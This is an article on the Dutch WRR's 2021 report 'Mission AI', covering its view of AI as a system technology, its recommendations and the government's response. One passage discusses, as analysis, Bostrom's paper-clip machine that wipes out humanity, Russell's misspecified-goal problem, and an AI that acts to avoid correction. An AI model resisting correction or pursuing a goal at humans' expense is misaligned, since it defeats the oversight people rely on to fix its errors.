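# Mission AI: the Dutch government council's 2021 report on AI as a system technology

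## 2018 to 2021: the request for advice and the comparison with electricity

*Mission AI: The New System Technology* is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) by the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), published in Dutch as *Opgave AI* in November 2021 and in English in 2023. It mainly argues that AI, like the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, has so many uses that it changes a whole society over decades, in ways that nobody can foresee. The WRR (2021) used the slogan that AI is the combustion engine of the twenty-first century. The council drew five tasks for government and society from the history of the older technologies. In its formal reply, the Dutch government (2022) wrote that it had read the report with appreciation.

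### The council and the request

The WRR is an independent body that advises the Dutch government and parliament on long-term questions that no single ministry can handle. It started provisionally in 1972 and became permanent under an act of 30 June 1976. The King appoints its members, who also hold university chairs. The council chooses its own subjects, but the cabinet requested this one. The state secretary for economic affairs and climate policy submitted the request on 11 June 2018, according to the responsible minister's later letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Blok, 2021).

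The cabinet asked for advice because AI was spreading through nearly every sector. *Opgave ai* (Prins, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021) quotes its wish for research across disciplines into how AI affects "public values", meaning goods that a government has to guard, such as safety, health, equal treatment and freedom of choice. Ministers also asked whether their existing policy instruments were good enough.

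The WRR's *Verslag van de Hollands Spoor-bijeenkomst over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2018), the minutes of the project's opening meeting on 2 October 2018, gives more of the cabinet's thinking. The cabinet hoped AI would help predict crime and health risks, find unwanted material on social media and keep pupils from dropping out of school. It worried about discrimination, about systems that steer citizens' behaviour, and about how far anyone could check and correct them. More than seventy people from ministries, companies, universities and advisory councils came to the meeting, and the prime minister attended the first part.

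The work took almost three and a half years. Corien Prins, the council's chair and a professor of law and information technology at Tilburg, led it, with Haroon Sheikh and Erik Schrijvers as coordinators. The other authors were Eline de Jong, Monique Steijns and the council member Mark Bovens. The team interviewed more than 170 people. They adapted the English edition for foreign readers but did not update it, so it describes the state of AI as they knew it in 2021.

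At the 2018 meeting, the science journalist Bennie Mols pointed out that the Netherlands, unlike a growing number of countries, had no national AI strategy. State Secretary Mona Keijzer presented one, the Strategic Action Plan for AI, in October 2019. Along with the plan, the cabinet sent parliament two letters, one on AI and human rights and one on safeguards for the government's own data analysis.

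Two controversies showed why such safeguards mattered. A court banned System Risk Indication (SyRI), a government system for tracing fraud. In the childcare-benefits scandal, the tax administration, which used algorithms to look for fraudulent claims, wrongly accused thousands of parents. The scandal brought down Mark Rutte's third government. The WRR mentions both cases only in passing, as examples of a debate that had turned largely negative. It compares the period with the first years of the car, before seat belts, number plates or driving tests, when much was bound to go wrong because people lacked experience and clear rules. This is a generous reading of the benefits scandal, since Dutch law already forbade discrimination.

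### What the WRR means by AI

People at the 2018 meeting called AI a catch-all term, and the council devoted several pages to defining it. Defining AI as any use of algorithms would include pocket calculators and cookbook recipes, while defining it as the imitation of every human intellectual skill would exclude every system in use in 2021. Definitions by task work better, though the council noted that one of them, by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, also fits an ordinary thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and runs the heating until the room reaches a target.

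*Mission AI* uses the definition in *A definition of AI* (2018) by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. It defines AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their environment and taking action, "with some degree of autonomy", to achieve specific goals.

In *Mission AI*, Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers give two reasons for choosing such an open definition of AI. First, many people who talk about AI mean deep learning, the technique behind face recognition and programs that play the board game Go. A definition limited to deep learning would have left out most of the AI in government offices, which was simpler but still raised serious problems. Second, the meaning of the term keeps changing. Experts once considered chess the summit of human intelligence, but after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, chess gradually came to look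 like mere calculation.

Research on AI began in earnest in 1956, with a summer programme at Dartmouth College in the United States. Chess programs existed from the 1960s, and "expert systems" helped doctors make decisions from the 1980s, but the effect on the economy stayed small. According to the WRR, AI moved from the laboratory into society in the 2010s. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, investment rose, and police forces, customs services and hospitals began using AI. The council concedes that this account is simplified, because laboratories are part of society and people and ideas move back and forth. But it argues that companies, ministries, campaigners and citizens now influenced the development of AI alongside researchers.

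### From general purpose technology to system technology

The council makes its comparison in the fourth chapter of the English edition, starting with economists who tried to explain long waves of growth. Joseph Schumpeter traced them to sets of new technologies whose effect fades over time. Simon Kuznets spoke in 1971 of "epochal innovations". Carlota Perez counted five clusters of technology since the Industrial Revolution, including one of steam power and railways, one of steel and electricity, and one of oil, cars and mass production.

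A more precise idea came from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who introduced the term "general purpose technology" in 1992. A lawnmower has one use. A general purpose technology has countless uses, and it meets three conditions:

- Ubiquity: many sectors use it, in many different processes and products.
- Continuing technical improvement: its cost keeps falling and its efficiency keeps rising.
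- Complementary innovation: it leads people to invent other things that work with it, and productivity rises across the economy.

The council then tests AI against these conditions. Ubiquity is easy to show, since farms, factories, banks, hospitals and entertainment companies were already using AI in 2021. As evidence of improvement, the council cites the growth of computing power and a run of research milestones. On the third condition, complementary innovations, it admits in the fourth chapter that AI was too young for anyone to demonstrate them conclusively, and relies instead on forecasts of higher productivity from consultancies such as McKinsey, PwC and Deloitte. In the final chapter, however, it states without qualification that AI generates complementary innovations. That was a reasonable expectation in 2021, but unlike the other two conditions, it had not yet been established.

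Economists have also never agreed on a definition of general purpose technologies. By one count the literature contains twenty-eight, and some authors go as far back as the domestication of livestock. The printing press fits the category badly because it changed the world despite having a narrow range of uses.

The WRR avoids this quarrel by calling AI a "system technology" instead, while keeping the same three conditions. The economists mostly wanted to measure growth and date the start and end of each era, but the council wanted to know what a society has to rearrange when such a technology arrives. It didn't need a growth model or a complete list of eras for that.

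The word "system" has both a technical and a social meaning here. Technically, none of these inventions works alone, because electricity needs generators, cables and batteries, and AI needs data and hardware. Socially, each changes the systems around it, such as factories, households and cities, which then have to adapt by trial and negotiation. The WRR's *Artificial Intelligence*, a short web page about the project, describes the practical purpose as looking beyond current issues to make long-term recommendations.

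### The car, and why no list of values is complete

The council's most frequent example is the car. Its first owners drove for sport and even for their health, believing that the thin air at high speed was good for the lungs. City dwellers expected cars to rid the streets of horse manure and the disease that came with it. Cars did get rid of the manure, but people did not foresee that they would also pollute and make cities less pleasant to live in.

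The car's larger effects came later and had little to do with faster travel. Trains had already loosened the tie between home and work, and cars loosened it further, so planners laid out cities differently. Cars also gave young people a place away from their parents, and with it came drive-in cinemas, motels and a youth culture of their own. The car changed what people understood by freedom, privacy and autonomy. The historian Sarah Seo, whom the WRR cites, showed that although the car was a symbol of freedom, it also greatly increased the power of the state, above all the police, over citizens' private lives.

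Suppose that a government around 1900 had asked for a list of the public values that the car would affect. Road safety and hygiene would surely have been on it. Privacy would probably not, and nobody could have said whether the car would strengthen privacy or weaken it. (It did both.)

The council argued against answering the cabinet's question with a list of values. By 2021 more than 300 sets of ethical principles for AI existed, and most named the same values: transparency, explainability, privacy, non-discrimination, autonomy and liability. The council gave several reasons why no such list could be complete. AI was at an early stage, so any list was provisional. Each setting brings its own values, such as health in health care and safety in traffic, and AI can affect all of them because people can use it in every setting. Values also change as the technology affects them, as the history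 of the car shows. The council even objected to the word "impact", because it suggests that AI strikes a fixed society from outside and so hides the chance that AI might serve some values better than before. Its greatest fear was that officials would protect the values on the list and believe they had AI under control.

The council shows that a list is a poor basis for planning over several decades, which is why it organised its advice by tasks instead. But an incomplete list is still useful, as *Mission AI* acknowledges. A judge needs a named right against which to test a system such as SyRI, and "unpredictable effects on all values" is not one.

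### How far the comparison holds

The WRR lists several differences between AI and earlier technologies, and does not think that history repeats itself. AI is less tangible than an engine and exists only inside a product or service, much as electricity works inside a lamp or a radio. Researchers pursued both AI and electricity out of curiosity long before anyone saw a profit in them, whereas the builders of combustion engines had uses in mind from the start. Work on AI is more scattered than work in biotechnology, so common standards are harder to set.

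Society has also changed since the steam engine, which developed under a British state that largely left industry alone. Governments now regulate far more, although AI emerged when there was strong resistance to state guidance of the economy. Citizens, journalists and campaigners now have a voice that workers in the first factories lacked, and markets and trade rules cross borders.

One could object that AI is not a new entry on the list, because it runs on computers, which are already there. Perez's scheme has no separate cluster for AI, and its latest cluster is information technology. The WRR answers that AI has a separate scientific history, with its own booms and "winters", and that it became a social phenomenon decades after the computer did. These differences are enough to justify a separate report but are weaker grounds for treating AI as the fifth member of a series, though little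 in the council's advice depends on the count.

The council's list omits a more serious difference. The definition of AI that the WRR adopted includes goals and a degree of autonomy, which electricity and the steam engine lack. Mission AI discusses this elsewhere, using an idea from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. When a driver presses a brake pedal, a person makes one piece of technology act on another. In a self-driving car, the control system decides to brake without human involvement. Mission AI acknowledges that this raises questions of control, responsibility and liability.

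Sheikh and colleagues discuss two accounts of where such autonomy can lead, one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Russell describes the King Midas problem, in which a machine delivers exactly what its makers asked for and ruins something else they cared about. His example is a social media algorithm that was meant to increase clicks and did so by drawing users towards more extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. Bostrom imagines a highly intelligent machine that makes paper clips and wipes out humanity so that nothing will interfere with production. Sheikh and colleagues call the fear of malicious AI a myth, arguing that lust for power is a human trait that does not come with intelligence. But they agree with Russell that a capable system with a badly chosen goal is dangerous even without malice.

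The best reply in the council's defence is that the comparison concerns how societies adapt to a machine, however it works. Cars have no intentions, but they kill people, and societies responded with driving tests, inspections and compulsory insurance while holding human beings liable. According to the WRR, Catelijne Muller, a member of the EU expert group, made a similar argument at the 2018 meeting. She thought that existing liability law could deal with AI, and that giving AI systems legal personality would weaken the law's power to prevent harm.

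This reply works as long as people can see that a system is pursuing the wrong thing and can then change it. Earlier system technologies, such as the steam engine, never acted to avoid correction, so their history holds no lesson for an AI system that did. Sheikh and colleagues left that case aside partly because they thought it required artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, which they considered a very distant prospect.

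Much therefore depends on speed, and this is where the report has aged most. The council expected the embedding of AI to proceed in fits and starts over decades, because trust and working habits do not necessarily change faster than they used to. A handful of earlier technologies is weak evidence for any timetable. For the pace of the technology itself, Sheikh and colleagues relied on expert opinion. The writer Martin Ford had asked 23 specialists by what year there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, and their average answer was 2099. The report described all existing AI as "narrow", giving the example of a program that translates well but cannot recognise images. Single models can now do both, and can also write software.

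The council's case is stronger on slow adoption than on slow invention. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, yet in 2017 a cancer centre in Texas ended its work with the system because some of its recommendations were unsafe. However clever a tool is, a hospital has to test it, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. But electricity also needed cables, and cars needed roads and petrol stations, while much AI reaches people through phones and networks they already have, sometimes as an overnight update. The older technologies therefore give a fair idea of how long ministries, courts and hospitals need to adapt, but these institutions may have less time to do so with AI.

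## The report of November 2021: five tasks and eleven recommendations

To find its five tasks, the council searched the histories of the four older technologies for work that societies had to do each time before they could live with the new one. The WRR gave each task a question:

- Demystification: what are we talking about?
- Contextualisation: how will it work?
- Engagement: who should be involved?
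- Regulation: what rules are required?
- Positioning: how do we relate to other countries?

The questions widen in scope, from the technology itself to the places where people use it, the groups it affects, society as a whole and the rest of the world. Sheikh and colleagues describe each task as a different way to protect public values.

The council calls the tasks universal because electricity and the car raised the same five questions as AI, and because each question concerns something every society has, such as public debate, businesses and relations with other states. Who carries out the tasks varies by country. Campaigners and associations, for example, play a different role in a democracy such as Germany than in China.

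The WRR numbers the tasks but warns against treating them as separate or consecutive. Demystification helps engagement, because people who misunderstand AI can hardly take part in decisions about it. Engagement in turn needs rules that give people a say. A single measure can also serve several tasks. For example, a public list of government algorithms informs citizens and gives interest groups information they can use.

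Calling the five tasks "universal" is a strong claim, because the pattern is drawn mainly from four technologies, and mostly from their history in Europe and the United States. The headings are also so broad that it is hard to think of an important technology that would not fit them. They work better as a checklist than as a theory, because a government can use them to identify areas that need attention but not to decide what to do there. The council accepted that the tasks alone could not settle short-term policy, so it added two recommendations to each. It limited these to areas where it wanted the Dutch government to take more initiative, and left the rest to companies, researchers, journalists and citizens.

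### Demystification

System technologies attract myths because their many uses make them hard to picture. In 1917 General Electric advertised its appliances as servants that never complained. A few decades earlier Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, had campaigned for the electric chair to run on his rival's alternating current, so that the public would associate alternating current with death.

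The WRR's list of myths about AI includes the beliefs that it is rational and objective, that nobody can ever understand it, and that it might turn against humanity. The government may have encouraged the second belief, since its SyRI fraud system was originally called "Black Box".

The council thought the Dutch government tended either to turn to technology too quickly or to be too wary of it. Early in the pandemic, the government announced a coronavirus tracing app before anyone had asked what it would contribute or whether doctors would prefer something else. It then held a competition to build the app, but no entry met the conditions. SyRI and the benefits scandal, on the other hand, had made officials wary of algorithms in general.

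The report therefore first recommends that government make learning an explicit aim whenever it uses AI. The WRR wanted ministries to recruit and train people who understand the technology, and to secure access to data and algorithms in their contracts to avoid depending on suppliers. It also wanted them to start small IT projects, evaluate them quickly and expand those that work, instead of running large ones with fixed delivery dates.

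The council also wanted agencies to have explicit room to experiment and make mistakes without immediately having to answer to parliament for every failure, as long as public values do not suffer. But mistakes harmed families in the benefits scandal, and an agency cannot always know beforehand whether an experiment will hurt anyone. Small projects with short evaluations at least limit the damage.

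The second recommendation is to develop "AI literacy" among the public, beginning with algorithm registers, which are public lists of the algorithms that government bodies use. Amsterdam already had one, which included software for parking enforcement and for acting against illegal subletting. For each system it described the training data, how officials used the output and how the city dealt with bias. The inquiry into the benefits scandal had prompted parliament to pass a motion in January 2021 in favour of a register for the government's algorithms.

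The council thought registers worthwhile only if they started a conversation with the people the algorithms affect, and Prins and colleagues wanted periodic evaluation of the registers to be mandatory. The council also asked for information campaigns that reach beyond schools and workplaces, and for more investment in AI that does obvious good, such as saving energy. It wanted the government to publicise these uses. This last action fits poorly under demystification, because a government that buys AI and advertises its merits is an interested party, and citizens have reason to discount its enthusiasm.

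### Contextualisation

A machine that works in a laboratory may still fail on a farm. The first tractors were less reliable than horses and needed a new network of suppliers. They first proved useful on the open prairie of the American Midwest, where there were too few animals to work the land, and for a long time people expected farmers to keep both horses and tractors.

The Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System, which predicts where crimes will happen, directed officers to public parks to prevent car theft. Thieves tend to steal cars where people gather, and people gather in parks, but cars aren't allowed there. The WRR concluded that officers need a way of working that lets them correct the system's mistakes and use its predictions to correct their own. It did not conclude that police should ignore the system's advice, because an algorithm may also find a real pattern that no officer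 has thought of.

The third recommendation is that the government choose a Dutch "AI identity", meaning a set of fields on which the country would concentrate, and find out what each field needs technically. Machines may need their environment changed so that they can cope with it, as road builders did for the car. The council calls this "enveloping". Self-driving vehicles, for example, might need special signs, or zones such as industrial estates where they meet fewer surprises. The government could not do this for every sector, so the council wanted it to choose a few and use its own purchasing to create demand in them.

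The candidates included parts of agriculture and horticulture, infrastructure and logistics, where the country was already strong. They also included health care and public administration, where government has its own duties. There are good reasons for public involvement where the market would leave users dependent on a few suppliers, as was already happening with software in parts of agriculture. But the council did not rank its candidates, and a list that covers food, transport, health and government excludes little.

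The fourth recommendation is about the people who work with AI. Rules often require a person to remain responsible for a decision, but the WRR doubted that people can always fulfil that responsibility. A driver, for example, cannot react in time when a self-driving car makes a mistake. People who are used to a system being right also tend to stop questioning it, especially under pressure, which is known as automation bias.

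The council proposed training and certificates for individuals as well as for products and organisations, perhaps as an "AI licence". Only people who actively work with AI or are responsible for its use would have to prove their skills, just as electricians need a qualification to work on wiring but people who use electricity do not. The training would be mainly practical, with emergency procedures and regular refresher courses. The council also wanted auditors and supervisors to examine how people and machines work together.

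The comparison with electricians is limited because the dangers of wiring are much the same in every house, whereas a teacher who uses software to advise on pupils' schooling and a nurse who works with a care robot need to know different things. The council left open whether the developer, the organisation or the user should hold the licence, and whether it should be compulsory.

### Engagement

Large companies and governments usually get a new technology first, so it initially tends to strengthen those who are already powerful. In the 1810s, English factory workers known as Luddites destroyed the machines their employers were installing, at a time when the state did little to protect workers. The council argues that the Luddites were defending their rights as workers rather than opposing progress, and that they slowed mechanisation and helped lay the foundations of the trade unions.

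By 2021 algorithms had disadvantaged women, ethnic minorities and poorer citizens, and campaigners were calling for bans on facial recognition and autonomous weapons. The WRR saw plenty of protest but little cooperation to improve AI. Dutch digital-rights groups such as Bits of Freedom understood the technology, but most organisations representing employees, patients or tenants lacked this understanding, even though they knew far more than programmers about the people concerned.

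The fifth recommendation is to strengthen these organisations. The government should include AI in its grants and training programmes, bring interest groups together with the digital-rights groups, and consult them early and regularly. It should also point them to powers they already have. For example, Dutch employers need the consent of their works council, which represents staff, before they process employees' personal data. Works councils had paid too little attention to AI that monitors people at work.

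The sixth recommendation is to make sure that developers get feedback both from a system's users, such as doctors and police officers, and from the people it affects, such as patients and suspects. This feedback is hard to get. A company that uses software to select job applicants never finds out how good the rejected candidates would have been. A school that uses software to advise on a pupil's level has to wait years for the result, and if the pupil does better than predicted, nobody can tell whether the software was wrong or the pupil worked harder. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle, so the council suggested letting a few authorised people see the sensitive information.

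The council called the benefits scandal a tragic example of too little feedback. It asked for a mandatory feedback standard for AI in government, covering municipalities, executive agencies and every field where decisions weigh heavily on citizens. This is one of the report's most concrete proposals and probably one of its most useful, provided that somebody has a duty to act on the complaints, because a form for reporting errors does not guarantee that a wrongly accused parent gets a correction.

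### Regulation

The council bases its account of regulation on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, lawmakers can easily influence how it develops, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it, people have arranged their lives around it, and a few firms may be powerful enough to resist regulation.

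Governments have intervened in new technologies both too heavily and too late. British laws of the nineteenth century required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a red flag, which made the vehicle much less useful. Governments waited too long to intervene in the internet, and repairing its security would now mean rebuilding large parts of it.

The council thought the dilemma real but too simple. A technology's problems usually become visible before one way of using it becomes fixed, while change is still possible. The council said lawmakers should begin by clarifying existing law. In 1921, for example, the Dutch supreme court had to decide whether the law on theft covered electricity, which cannot be picked up and carried away. Lawmakers should then listen to warnings from courts, supervisors and members of parliament, and legislate more firmly as they learn more.

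The Netherlands regulated cars in roughly this way, introducing a speed limit in towns in 1957, one on motorways in 1974, compulsory front seat belts in 1975 and regular roadworthiness tests in 1982. This history shows that gradual regulation can work, but also that it may leave people unprotected for a long time.

The most important new law for AI was the AI Act, a European Union regulation that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as the scoring of citizens' behaviour by public authorities, and set requirements for others. The council considered such a law necessary because codes of conduct that companies write for themselves are hard to enforce, and the companies with the most troubling products tend not to sign them. It also thought that an industry should not decide by itself where society wants AI.

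But the WRR also thought the Act insufficient. The draft set minimum requirements for managing the risks of AI on the European market. It left out competition between digital services, the archiving of government algorithms and much of administrative law. It also could not determine what a society wants to use AI for. And a law that assesses applications one at a time may miss their combined effects. Each doorbell with facial recognition might pass a test, even though a street full of them would make it hard to walk there unobserved.

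The seventh recommendation is therefore a broad legislative agenda for the "digital living environment", the council's term for the digital surroundings in which people live and work. The council modelled it on Dutch land-use planning and on a 1998 government paper about law for the "information superhighway", which proposed new laws and ranked them by priority. The new agenda should likewise contain goals, principles of governance, a set of instruments and a plan for carrying it out. Automated decisions, liability, archiving and the legal status of autonomous systems needed attention soon. Prins and colleagues want a change from reaction to "regie", the Dutch word for directing a film or a play, which the English edition translates as the weaker "action".

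The eighth recommendation is to steer three developments by law: the spread of surveillance, the public sector's dependence on private companies, and the concentration of power in a few of them. The WRR wanted the government to review its policy on surveillance, speed up changes to competition law, contribute to the EU's draft rules for large platforms and stop favouring the biggest suppliers in its purchasing. It also wanted the state to secure control of essential digital facilities in health care and education, and to build them itself if necessary. Dutch universities had already run into this problem with Google, which claimed sole control over the metadata from the software it supplied to them and could change its terms without asking.

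The council warned that if government waited too long, other parties would decide how society uses AI, and this would be almost impossible to reverse. But the report's own historical examples show that late action is possible, though slow and expensive. American authorities broke up Standard Oil after it had become a giant, and they made the telephone monopoly AT&T give up patents. The council's better argument for acting early is that government itself can become dependent on others, because a ministry that has lost the staff and data to do a job cannot easily take it back.

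### Positioning

The council concluded that countries gain more from cooperating on a new technology than from trying to keep it to themselves. Governments tend to see a new technology as a race between nations, with some reason, since railways helped Prussia to defeat France in 1870 and 1871. But Britain, which did most to develop the steam engine, gained no lasting advantage from it, and an engine by the American George Henry Corliss eventually took over the British market. Cooperation is especially important for a small country. Dutch companies such as ASML, which supply hardware for AI, were already caught up in the trade conflict between the United States and China, and the Netherlands could do little about that alone.

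The ninth recommendation is "AI diplomacy", mainly through the EU. The WRR had in mind joint research modelled on CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, and shared services such as Gaia-X, a European data and cloud project. It also stressed technical standards, because China was trying to have its own standards accepted as the norm. It advised the government to choose the fields and forums that matter most, set goals for each, involve researchers and standards bodies in its policymaking, and watch for foreign rules that could harm Dutch interests. The government could also work with countries such as Canada or South Korea on some subjects. The council presents this as a move from nation to network, but national interest remains a large part of the plan, which also suggests protecting key companies from takeovers.

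The tenth recommendation is to prepare the country's defences for AI. Autonomous weapons received most of the attention at the time, but the council also worried about threats to civilian life. It pointed to deepfakes, political messages that use personal data to target small groups, and the sale of surveillance equipment abroad by countries such as China and Russia, which it called the export of "digital dictatorship". It advised the government to find out how foreign powers use such techniques, include these threats in its annual Cyber Security Assessment and support European efforts to depend less on others.

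The council also wanted the Netherlands to block imports of this equipment and to stop exporting its own technology to countries that would use it for repression. This would be hard to do, since the same camera can be used to count cyclists or to follow dissidents. The WRR admitted that it was not obvious how to win an information war, but saw this as a reason to start building expertise at once.

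### The AI coordination centre

Prins and colleagues presented the report to the prime minister in a letter of 5 November 2021. In it, they answered the cabinet's question about its policy instruments by saying that AI needed a more solid "policy infrastructure". The eleventh and final recommendation is to start building one with an AI coordination centre, backed by a committee of ministers.

The council again reasoned by analogy with the car. As traffic grew, the Netherlands put one agency in charge of motorways and created others to register vehicles and test drivers. The council expected AI to require something similar, and the draft AI Act would in any case oblige each member state to appoint a supervisor. Britain already had an Office for Artificial Intelligence, and the United Arab Emirates had an AI ministry.

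The WRR thought it too early for a Dutch ministry of AI or a separate regulator. Such bodies take much time and money to set up, and could overlap with existing ones. A central algorithm authority would need to know the rules and practices in health care, transport and defence thoroughly, which the council considered nearly impossible. But the council was also dissatisfied with the existing situation, because officials across government faced similar questions about AI, often knew little about it and had no regular way of learning from one another.

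The centre was meant to change this. It would bring ministries, supervisors and executive agencies together and act as a contact point for the EU. Each year it could publish a survey of AI in the Netherlands for parliament to review, much as parliament already did with a yearly report on the nation's well-being. It would also help carry out the other recommendations, for example by developing the AI licence for government employees and coordinating the legislative agenda. A council of outside experts could advise it.

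The centre would have no power to make policy, at least at first, which is why the WRR insisted on the committee of ministers. When the centre found a problem that concerned several ministries, the committee could decide quickly and give the decision political backing. The WRR wanted the centre to be independent but to fall under one or more ministries, so the centre's influence would depend heavily on whether ministers listened to it. The committee would also deal with other major digital questions, such as resilience against cyberattacks, and would have to divide its time between them and AI.

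## 2021 to 2023: the cabinet's reply and the vote in parliament

Computable, a Dutch IT trade magazine, opened its article on the report with the coordination centre and the committee of ministers. Dutch cabinets have standing sub-councils, where the relevant ministers discuss complicated subjects such as defence or intelligence outside the full cabinet meeting. They also have temporary committees, like the one on Covid-19, which last only as long as the cabinet that set them up. The WRR wanted a standing committee, which would have outlived a change of government.

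The manager of the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), Kees van der Klauw, said that it fully supported the council's conclusions and recommendations, and that government had to develop and maintain an integrated policy. The coalition was founded in 2019 as a partnership of companies, government, research bodies and civil society. Ministers later cited it as a reason not to build the centre.

On 8 December 2021 Blok, the outgoing minister of economic affairs, sent the report to parliament. He left the reply to the next cabinet because the report was long and complex and contained many recommendations. He thought a reply might come before the summer of 2022. The cabinet replied on 7 October 2022, almost eleven months after the report was published.

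In April, while the cabinet's reply was still pending, the lower house's committee on digital affairs asked the new minister, Micky Adriaansens, to consider in her answer whether laws on AI would be workable (Tweede Kamer, *Verzoek inzake de kabinetsreactie op het WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie'*, 2022). In May the WRR's chair, Prins (2022), drew on the report in a lecture to MPs about holding government to account. She told them that the digital side of government deserved every MP's attention, not just that of the committee's specialists.

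### What the cabinet accepted

The cabinet's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022) is a letter signed by six ministers and state secretaries, with an eighteen-page annex that answers the recommendations one by one. The cabinet fully endorsed the report's central idea that AI was a system technology with a fundamental effect on the economy and society. It also agreed that no single ministry could deal with AI and that the work would never be finished. It added that AI's effects on public values were not only negative, and gave examples such as software that helps doctors diagnose cancer and drones that inspect wind turbines.

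This agreement committed the cabinet to little, since a government can call AI a system technology and still reject every proposal in the report. The cabinet made a firmer commitment on the algorithm register, promising to set one up and eventually to require government bodies by law to use it, at least for high-risk algorithms. Each entry would give an algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and the reasons why its use was proportionate. Each body would remain responsible for its own entries, and the cabinet asked those that had recently screened their algorithms to publish as many as possible by the end of 2022. Parliament had already asked for a register in January 2021, so the WRR's proposal already had some support.

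The cabinet also announced a supervisor for algorithms, to start in 2023, and a single framework of safeguards for government bodies that use algorithms. It promised to test beforehand whether the register, the framework and the new supervisory tasks would be workable, which was close to what the committee had asked for in April.

### Existing programmes and European law

On most other points the cabinet agreed with the WRR's aim and listed work already under way. Some of this work matched the advice well. The WRR had recommended small projects with quick evaluations, and the interior ministry already had an innovation budget for these. The government was also expanding its courses for civil servants, although according to a footnote in the annex, specialists were scarce and the shortage would not end soon.

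Other answers missed the point of the recommendation. The WRR wanted to strengthen organisations that represent patients, employees or people in poverty, so that they could speak up about AI. The cabinet replied that NL AIC ran online training for care workers, teachers and the creative industry. Such training may help a nurse use AI more sensibly, but it does not help a patients' association challenge a hospital's software. The cabinet's other example was closer to what the WRR had recommended: a working group at the Social and Economic Council that included employee and employer organisations.

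The cabinet also said it endorsed the proposal for mandatory feedback on government AI. As an example of good practice, it described how the Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays out state pensions, had consulted panels of about 250 citizens on its algorithms. But for obligations it relied on existing guidelines for government algorithms and on the draft AI Act, which required suppliers and users of high-risk systems to keep each other informed. It did not propose the binding standard for the whole government that the WRR had asked for.

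The cabinet also relied on the draft AI Act to answer the point about training and certificates. The act would require organisations to assign human oversight of high-risk systems to suitably competent people, and technical standards would later define "suitable". On the power of large technology companies, the cabinet fully agreed that rules on data collection were not enough and that the market itself had to change. It thought the EU could do this most effectively and pointed to new European laws on platforms, competition and data. That is a strong argument for a country the size of the Netherlands, but it left open what the government would do with its own purchasing, which it could change without EU approval.

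The cabinet responded on AI diplomacy with a long list of partnerships, trade missions and negotiations. It was more reserved about the WRR's proposal to include information warfare in the annual cybersecurity assessment. It explained that the assessment dealt mainly with cyber incidents and that a separate report on hostile states already covered disinformation where relevant. It was reluctant to promise anything about the contents of either document because, it said, both were produced without political direction.

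### What it declined

The cabinet refused to pick a few fields for a Dutch "AI identity". Because AI had such broad effects, it preferred to fund knowledge that many sectors could use, such as methods of sharing data. This followed reasonably from the WRR's own premise that AI matters everywhere. But the WRR had proposed choosing because adapting roads, farms or hospitals to AI is expensive, and the cabinet did not say how it would allocate that effort. The cabinet defined the identity as a commitment to "human-centred" AI that is transparent, explainable and free of discrimination, which almost any country could also adopt.

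The cabinet also rejected the broad legislative agenda. It thought it "not useful" to make broad choices in advance about how to regulate, because the right instrument (a law, a subsidy, a guideline, self-regulation) depends on the context. It considered the existing legal foundation solid, with constitutional rights and European privacy law at its core, and expected EU legislation to add a good deal to it. The WRR also believed that lawmakers should learn as they go, but it wanted the goals and a set of instruments on paper beforehand.

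The cabinet offered an Official Committee on Digitalisation, which had started that summer, in place of the coordination centre and the committee of ministers. Its members were directors-general, the civil servants ranked just below secretaries-general, and came from almost all ministries. The ministries would support the committee by holding regular meetings on AI, gathering input from executive agencies, supervisors and outside parties, and tracking relevant research and policy.

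A draft of the reply was slightly more ambitious and contained passages about an "AI unit", according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's internal note of 30 September, *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport 'Opgave AI. De nieuwe systeemtechnologie'* (2022). Officials changed the passages after a discussion in the new committee on 31 August, because the ministries could not agree on the unit's form or staffing. According to the note, the cabinet had also decided on taking office not to create another sub-council. Adriaansens (2022) sent the note to parliament on 18 October. She explained that nobody had drawn up the decision note required for such letters since 20 September, that this was a mistake, and that parliament could treat the internal note as the decision note.

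So the ministries had considered a small, separate unit for AI but could not agree on who should staff it. The published reply presents the chosen arrangement only as a way to strengthen coordination. The disagreement is also some evidence for the WRR's diagnosis that AI policy lacked a centre.

### The debate of 25 January 2023

The committee had planned to discuss the reply on 6 October 2022 but postponed the debate to January. Only four MPs attended, but with ChatGPT by then available to the public, they spoke with more urgency than the cabinet had in its reply. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD, Adriaansens's liberal party, had published a newspaper article on the day of the debate that was written entirely by ChatGPT.

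Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV, a right-wing opposition party, called the reply window dressing. She listed typical answers from it, such as that something was on the agenda, that Brussels was dealing with it or that the cabinet was conducting a dialogue. She said that writing down plans was different from carrying them out, and that after a year she had expected an implementation plan with dates. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, a social-liberal party in the governing coalition, reminded her of the new supervisor and the register. Van Weerdenburg conceded that these were real results, but thought they were the only ones.

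Van Weerdenburg also attacked the money for digital skills, which she first put at 200 million euros a year. Nobody in the room corrected the figure, but it must be a slip, either hers or the transcriber's. The letter and its annex both give 2 million a year for 2022 to 2026, or 10 million in total, and later in the debate she herself referred to a "pot of 10 million".

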